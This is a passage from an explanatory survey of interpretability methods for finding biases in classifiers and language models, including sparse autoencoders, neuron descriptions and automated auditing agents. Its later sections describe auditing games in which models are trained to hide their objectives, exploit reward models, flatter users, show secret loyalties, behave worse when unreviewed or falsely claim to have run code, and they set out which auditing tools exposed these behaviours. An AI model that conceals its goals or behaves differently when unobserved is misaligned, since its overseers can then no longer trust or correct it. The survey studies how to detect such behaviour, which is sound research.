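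The biases in SAIA's planted models are less likely to have been memorised, because Li and colleagues built the models for the study, but many could be guessed. Given only the fact that an apron detector is biased, a language model could reasonably suggest that the bias involves women or kitchens. The comparison did not include a system that guessed from the object's name alone, so the results do not show how much of SAIA's success required experiments. The best safeguard against guessing is the set of models whose biases run against stereotypes, because the obvious guess is wrong, and SAIA did worse on these.

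Predictive scores also have limits. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, researchers scored explanations of features inside a language model. Explanations from an agent that ran experiments scored 82%, those from a simpler automated method scored 84%, and those from human experts who could run experiments scored 58%. The experts may have written worse explanations, or the score may measure something other than understanding. The researchers take the result as weak evidence that such scores have a ceiling, perhaps because the features are not clean enough to describe.

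Haklay and colleagues propose a test that swaps the internal weights of two components. If the components do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. The test needs no answer key or generated examples. They used it to score, from −1 to 1, how well an agent had grouped components by function. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07. The test depends only on the model's behaviour, so a plausible guess scores well only if that behaviour supports it. But it checks only the groupings, so a correct group can still have a wrong description.

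## A profession classifier and its internal features

MAIA made a dog classifier less biased by selecting neurons that responded to a breed regardless of the background. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on a text classifier, but a person made the selection, and chose internal features instead of neurons. They call the method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

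The classifier was a linear model fitted to the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It read a short professional biography and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a public collection that also records each person's gender. The researchers planted a bias by training only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the profession perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

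### Splitting the activity into features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a person who looks at the texts that activate it may see no pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the model's activity in units that are easier to read. It expresses the activity x at one point in the model, for one word or part of a word, as

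x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x, and trained the autoencoders to minimise

‖ε‖ + 0.1 · (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity spread over many features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each word with a few strongly active features. It was trained on about two billion words and word fragments of general text, without labels for gender or profession, so nobody chose the features in advance.

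Volunteers from a group of machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the most influence on the profession classifier averaged 81.5, randomly chosen features 52.8, and the most influential neurons 36.0.

### Reading 67 features

To find the features that drive the classifier, the researchers estimated what would happen if they switched each one off:

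effect = loss with the feature set to 0 − loss with the feature as it is

The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's effect is about 0.4. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients. This step needs only the biased training data, in which gender and profession are indistinguishable, so it returns features for both.

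It returned 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they refitted the linear classifier on the same biased data.

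The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced biographies. A classifier that ignores gender should score 50 in the second column. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier limited to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
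| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, these averages also show how accuracy differed between them. The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the people who fit the gender stereotype (male professors and female nurses), but only about 24% of those who don't (female professors and male nurses). SHIFT lowered the first figure to roughly 92% and raised the second to roughly 84%.

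The researchers' choices worked as well as choices based on gender labels, and better for the worst group. They could not make the same comparison for neurons, because they found almost none of them interpretable enough to judge.

As evidence of discovery, this experiment has the same weakness as the one with wolves and snow. The researchers apparently read the features themselves, and they had built the dataset around gender. Someone who didn't know about the bias might have made different choices. The better accuracy doesn't prove discovery either, because the keyword method raised profession accuracy to 83.3% without identifying any bias. For that method, the researchers listed 20 words that ought to matter, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier's only input was how closely each biography's representation matched them.

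SHIFT has an advantage over the methods that propose biases, because its reader only has to decide whether a feature belongs to the task. For example, a reader could remove a feature for unusual punctuation without having suspected that punctuation mattered.

However, the reader sees only what the autoencoder has captured. The unexplained remainder ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and it could contain a bias. Features can also have gaps. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them because other features represent those words instead. Deleting a "female" feature with such gaps would leave part of the bias in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists instability as a known problem, meaning that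 retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

### A language model in place of the reader

People can read 67 features for one classifier, but they can't feasibly do this for hundreds of autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the features. They showed it five passages that activated each feature and five words that the feature made more likely, and it rated how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or "nurse", from 0 to 4. They then deleted influential features that it rated as unrelated to the task.

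Their aim was to compare autoencoders, which they scored by

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with correct training − original accuracy)

With the figures from the SHIFT experiment, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so the deletion achieved 86% of the possible improvement.

The evidence that the judge's choices match a person's is weak. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. After the revisions, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They appear to have measured this on the same 60 examples, so agreement could be lower on new ones. They don't report how well two people would agree, so it's unclear whether a second person would have matched their labels better than the judge did.

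The judge's typical mistake was to rate a related feature 0. In this procedure, that mistake on a nursing feature would delete information the classifier needs. To compensate, the researchers treated any rating of 1 or more as related.

They also found that scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. This suggests the judge had little influence on which autoencoders did best, but it doesn't suggest that the judge's choices were right. Without the judge, the researchers can select features by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict gender. This is faster but requires gender labels, so somebody must already know which bias to look for.

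The 2025 benchmark *SAEBench* uses that second approach. Karvonen and colleagues say that both people and a language model confirmed that the selected features matched the intended concepts, and that leaving out the judge avoids its cost and possible biases. The benchmark automates removing a known bias, whereas SHIFT was meant for unknown ones.

The evaluation also no longer involves deciding what counts as a bias. In the 2024 experiments, classifiers built on a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, relied mostly on profession even after training on biased data. To produce a measurable change, Karvonen and colleagues deleted the profession features and measured how much better the classifiers recognised gender. A high score therefore means that an autoencoder separates two named concepts, regardless of which one a person would want to keep.

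Language models have agreed with people more closely on a different task. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people and language models used a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to other questions. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3 did much worse. So a result for one judge and task may not apply to another.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

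Claude judged the features from raw examples, but many systems first summarise the examples in a sentence. A judge that reads only this summary depends on its accuracy. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way to write and score such summaries.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a procedure with three stages. First, GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and writes a short description of what they have in common. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word, on a scale from 0 to 10. The third stage computes the simulation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

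OpenAI's summary of the project reports that the vast majority of the descriptions of 307,200 neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by paid contractors. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, which is evidence that the score reflects plausibility. But GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting a neuron's activity from a description, so a low score may sometimes result from a poor prediction rather than a poor description.

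A high score can be misleading too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The test text consists of five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The error will show only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is

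1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the wrong description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues therefore wrote test sentences to fit each description and searched for text that activated the neuron but did not fit the description. They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases that activated it (recall). For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence. Among these 300 descriptions, the simulation score did not predict accuracy (correlation −0.1).

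A newer form of scoring has a different weakness: a good score is weak evidence that a feature matters. In *SAEBench*, GPT-4o mini reads a description of a feature and predicts which of 14 passages will activate it. Ten passages are random and four activate the feature. Since most features are rarely active, a judge that always answered "none" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained language model with random weights. The descriptions of their features scored only slightly lower than those for the trained model, although the features were much worse at removing a spurious correlation.

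### Swapping a neuron's activity

Even an accurate description of when a neuron is active doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. To test this, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on the concept in the description. For a neuron described as representing years, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023 and record the neuron's activity. They then rerun the original sentence, replacing the neuron's activity with the recorded activity. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to "2001".

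Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions implied. Testing for a causal role is much stricter than testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity, and it may be too strict for single neurons. If the model represents the year across many neurons, swapping one of them will change little, even if its description is correct. Huang and colleagues also doubt that individual neurons are the right units to explain.

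SHIFT avoids part of this problem because it measures a feature's effect on the classifier before anyone interprets the feature. The researchers then confirmed that deleting the chosen features reduced the classifier's reliance on gender. But they deleted 55 features together, so the result supports their choices as a set and doesn't confirm what each feature represents.

### Agents that revise descriptions

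*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, an agent that looks for counterexamples to its own descriptions of features inside language models, much as SAIA does for image models. Given a description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then runs them all through the model. It scores the description on seven measures, including how well it predicts the feature's activity and how much that activity differs between the two groups. The agent uses the weakest results to propose revisions, then tests those.

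One feature started with the description "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French in such texts, and all four revisions mentioned French. Leaving out the language would matter in a search for bias, because a person checking a classifier of technical questions would probably keep a feature about troubleshooting but might remove one for French.

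For another feature, descriptions as different as "coding snippets and equations" and "medical research" did about equally well. InterpAgent marked the feature as ambiguous and reported both.

For each feature, the researchers compared an initial description with up to four revisions. One of the revisions ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, a revision would often rank first even if revising didn't improve the descriptions. With five equally good descriptions, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance, or closer to 50% if the revisions were nearly identical to one another. The agent also guided its revisions with the same seven measures that the researchers used to rank the descriptions. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, on new texts.

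InterpAgent can search for features as well as describe them. It searches by comparing groups of texts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages, so somebody has to think of the difference first. InterpAgent can also change a feature's activity to see whether the model's output changes, but by default this causal test doesn't affect the ranking of descriptions.

### Purple broccoli

Some methods have a language model describe its own internal activity. In one, Patchscopes, researchers copy the model's hidden representation of a word from one sentence into another, then have the model answer a question about it. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, found that the answer can reflect what is usually true instead of what the representation contains. When they took the representation of "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question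 about whether the colour was green or purple, the model answered "green".

To measure the problem, they described objects as having a less common colour and recorded how often four language models reported that colour. The models did worse on objects for which they had a strong default colour, with drops of 11.84% to 28.47% and an average of 18.84%. The questions offered the correct colour as one of two options, but someone looking for an unknown bias could not offer the right answer in advance.

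Their remedy, BALOR, asks the same question a second time with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the copied representation. The answer to this version shows the model's default, which BALOR subtracts:

corrected score = (1 + α) · score with the copied representation − α · score with the ordinary word

Suppose the copied representation gives 3.0 for green and 2.5 for purple, while the ordinary word gives 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 1, green gets 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and purple gets 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0, so the answer changes to purple. BALOR improved on existing methods by up to 33%. But the correct answer in these tests was always the less common one, so any method that pushed the model away from its default answer would also tend to score better. Testing BALOR on broccoli described as green would show whether it recovers what the representation contains or merely favours unusual answers.

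The dataset also covers gender, age and culture, where the same error could hide a bias. A language model that relies on the stereotype instead of the representation will say that a classifier associates nursing with women. This description will be correct if the classifier has that bias. But if the classifier has learned to associate nursing with men, a developer who trusts the description may correct it in the wrong direction.

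The SHIFT experiment used a very familiar association, between nurses and women. As with SAIA, a language model could succeed on such a test by guessing the bias rather than reading it from the evidence, so its success would be little guide to how it would handle a bias that nobody expects. A deletion experiment is more reliable for unusual biases, because its result depends on how the classifier behaves without the feature, not on the label anyone has given it.

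## Language models with planted behaviours

Switching off a feature can confirm a bias, but somebody has to find the feature first. An auditing game tests how well that search works. One party trains a model to have a particular tendency, and usually also trains it not to reveal that tendency when asked. A second party, which doesn't know what the tendency is, has to find it. In a language model, the planted bias is often a slant in what the model writes, such as a preference for one country's interests, whereas in the image models it was reliance on something in the picture.

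### Chocolate in recipes

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had dozens of small biases with a single hidden cause. It had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that imitate human ratings when scoring a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which tests a later method on the same model, the researchers gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Another was that reward models penalise nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin.

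The researchers made these biases up, so nobody could guess them from general knowledge, unlike many of the biases in the SAIA benchmark. But *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that when biases are invented, a reviewer who sees only the outputs also can't recognise that the model is exploiting anything.

Four teams of people investigated the model, using techniques that included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data. The one team without access to the data failed, but a single failure can't show whether the cause was the missing data or the team's skill. If the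 data did matter that much, outside auditors are at a disadvantage, because they can rarely search a developer's training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the data and reading the model's internals were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too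 favourable.

*Diff Mining* instead looks for words that the model scores higher after fine-tuning. For this model, these words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "AI", the last of which points to the theme connecting the biases. The method needs another version of the model for comparison.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Testing on a single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. AuditBench therefore contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They all play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. At least half of these behaviours are systematic preferences, but some, such as inventing citations, are not biases.

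| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions |
| Opposition to AI regulation | Is sceptical when discussing specific legislation |
| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats others normally |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information from users who might harm animals |
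| Self-promotion | Slants summaries in its own favour |
| Deference | Agrees with users who are wrong |
| Flattery | Always compliments the user |

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment make 56 models. All of them still displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

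The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and instructed to identify the planted behaviour. It can chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits ten guesses, and a language-model judge decides whether any of them matches the behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each of the 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

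This way of scoring is lenient. An investigator that is right once and wrong nine times succeeds. Like the SAIA benchmark, AuditBench also has no models without a planted behaviour to test for false alarms. The scoring can also count a real discovery as a failure, because the researchers did not remove Llama's existing biases. An investigator might sometimes succeed just by listing common chatbot faults, but this can't explain all the successes, because the investigator with chat alone identified deference to users, a well-known fault, in only 17 of 64 attempts.

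### Which tools helped

The best tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. Each tool had a basic version and a version with a helper, a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and collects the results.

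| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected in advance by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was decisive partly because investigators neglected the basic tools. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

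Text completion succeeded in 58.0% of attempts overall, but the rate varied widely with how the model was trained. It was 86.6% for document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% for those with stronger concealment. Since the four kinds of model are equally numerous, the overall rate implies only about 31% for models trained on conversations. A document-trained model has learned thousands of texts that describe its own behaviour, so when it continues a text it may reproduce part of that description, which is more obvious evidence than most natural biases leave.

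The effect of tools that read or alter internal activity depended even more on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, they made almost no difference. Under stronger concealment, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. Conversation-trained models with stronger concealment were the hardest. On these, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

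With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight by revealing active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, raised it to 14. But this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

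None of the tools that use internal activity helped find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different AI laboratories, which is in effect a counterfactual test of the user's employer.

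Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Petri's conversations raised the number of attempts that identified deference from 17 of 64 to 41, but lowered it for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Investigators who read the summaries tested the model themselves only about a third as often. The summaries correctly described one model as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators misread this as sycophancy. Steering models towards honesty, by adding a direction to their internal activity, often made them describe faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

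### When a model's explanation is missing or false

Reading a model's internals should be most valuable when the model's own explanations are no use. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small language models based on Gemma 2 2B. Each model receives ten named facts about a case and answers yes or no, for example whether to buy a car given its brand, colour and horsepower. They planted a random decision rule in each model, based on one to four of these facts. A third of the models also learned to explain the rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

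The auditor receives ten cases with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same cases. One language model infers a rule from this evidence, and another applies the rule to 90 new cases. Accuracy is the share of the audited model's decisions on the new cases that the rule predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

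best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new case already provide. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit), the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. If the model's explanation is correct, the tool can add little, so a fair test has to control what the model reveals by itself.

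| Evidence, in addition to the ten examples | No explanation learned | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

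The model's own explanation was the best evidence when it was correct and the worst when it was false. The plain gradient and RelP, a related method that estimates each fact's contribution to the decision, helped in all three conditions. The autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into words, did not help.

A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It used the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and predicted the answer for each new case by a vote among all the trees it could find that fitted the ten examples. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped nearly as much as RelP, the best interpretability tool, but an auditor of a real model would not know that form.

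Someone looking for a bias mainly needs to know which facts the model uses, so accuracy may understate how useful the tools are for this purpose. For models that had learned no explanation, Zhong and colleagues compared the facts in the inferred rule with those in the true rule. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly included facts, was 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% with examples alone.

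They also examined why most tools failed. In the car-buying models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. Clark and colleagues had found the same fault in heatmaps in their watermark experiment.

### Testing how easily a model learns a bias

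Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a behaviour by trying to teach it. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples, but update only a random fraction p of the parameters that fine-tuning would normally adjust. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, this restricted training should be enough to bring it out. They measure

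recovered share = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

where a language-model judge scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour. Suppose a model scores 60 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, so its recovered share is 0.75. If a comparison model scores 16 and 80, its share is 0.20, and the first model probably had the behaviour already. The fraction matters, because with too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn quickly.

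In the first experiment, one model endorsed users' faulty reasoning only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish this model from a control trained to behave well, and they also failed on four other pairs of models. After training on 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour displayed it more than its control in all five pairs.

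Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using examples that were merely related to the planted behaviour. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid deployment. All seven learned more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the parameters. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the comparison model had no AuditBench training. A comparison with AuditBench models that had other planted behaviours would have been stricter, because it would have shown whether that training makes a model easier to change in general.

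The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour, against 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and the method doesn't identify which prompts trigger the behaviour.

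The games also differ in how much they give away at the start.

| Test | What the auditor starts with | What the auditor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 game | Knowledge that something is hidden, and for the successful teams samples of the training data | The objective and the biases it causes |
| AuditBench | Knowledge that there is a planted behaviour, and unlimited choice of what to ask | The behaviour |
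| Pando | Ten named facts per case, and ten decisions | Which facts the model uses, and how |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Examples of a suspected behaviour, permission to retrain the model, and a comparison | Whether the model has the behaviour |

Limited-parameter fine-tuning therefore tests for a bias somebody can already describe. To search for unknown biases, an auditor would need a set of examples for each of many candidates, and would still miss any bias nobody had proposed.

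### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant most behaviours by briefly training a finished model on a single theme. Such training may leave clearer traces than a bias that developed gradually. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated this by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They trained 61 models based on two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One group preferred Italian dishes whenever food came up, while the others had false beliefs about baking or habitually mentioned submarines.

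The most realistic of the seven training methods used OLMo's published training data. For the food preference, the researchers rewrote some of the original examples to favour Italian dishes and repeated the training stage that used them, so the model acquired the preference along with everything else it learned at that stage. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour displayed it about equally often, because a model that displayed it more often might be easier to audit for that reason alone.

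Even so, the results varied widely. Activation oracles led to the right answer in an average of 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models, but only 10.8% on those with the realistic training. The researchers trained another 96 models on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. When that model had been directly trained, the rate was 16.3%. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the variation is not just noise. However, Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the baking beliefs.

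The tools also did best when they could compare a model with the version from before the behaviour was planted. An auditor of a deployed model often lacks that earlier version, as the engineer in the hospital-tag study did.

Planting a behaviour can have side effects too. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models finished their own reply and then wrote the user's as well. An error in the data for the stronger concealment training caused this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates above come from the repeated experiments.

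Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, also found damage in the Pando models. Across 80 car-buying models, the quality of ordinary conversation was about 86% of the original model's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule. The logit lens's poor result in Pando may therefore be partly due to damage in the models, although this evidence is only a correlation.

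Wang and colleagues also planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They confirmed each bias with pairs of cases that differed only in whether the patient belonged to the group. An agent then audited 163 versions of the model, starting with ten answers to cases in which the bias was present. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Without interpretability tools, the agent was more successful when a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias more often (rank correlation 0.79).

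Less damage to a model did not always make its bias easier to see. The racial bias was more visible through a variant of the logit lens in models with better medical accuracy, but the gender bias was less visible in models that conversed better. An auditor therefore can't correct for planted biases being artificial by assuming that natural ones are always harder or always easier to find.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that three tools that had helped in auditing games did not help with naturally occurring behaviours. This may be because a planted behaviour shows up as content unrelated to the prompt, while a natural one depends on something in the prompt.

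## Language models as they are, tested by editing the prompt

Explanations of an ordinary model's behaviour can't be checked against a known answer, as they can when the behaviour was planted, but experiments with counterfactual prompts can supply part of that answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues automate such experiments with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and then looks for its cause.

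### From an odd answer to its cause

CHIVE works in four steps. First, the model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Second, an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers to each prompt and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected they are. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour appears in at least 30% of the answers, the investigator writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and that question then stays fixed.

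In the third step, the investigator edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model uses the fixed question to count how many show the behaviour. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 such experiments, some meant to rule out rival causes. In the fourth step, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees.

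In one example, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number between 0 and 1, and "floor" rounds down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names gave error rates between these two.

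| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| a, b | 3% |

Removing the rest of the script did not help, and a comment explaining what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. The parameter names often indicate a range in other code, but they have no effect on what this function returns. Gemma's reliance on them is therefore a bias, like the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag.

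People shaped the search, though nobody had to suspect parameter names in advance. Karvonen and colleagues report that the screening step took the most manual effort. With only a written rubric, the screener picked uninteresting behaviours with little variety, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its choices and improved its instructions and examples.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though that answer is correct. In the paper's tests on yes-or-no questions, predictions based on explanations from GPT-3.5 and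 GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time. The accuracy of the predictions did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues turned CHIVE's experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between.

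The wide gap reduces the effect of chance. For a behaviour with a true rate of 50%, the difference between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

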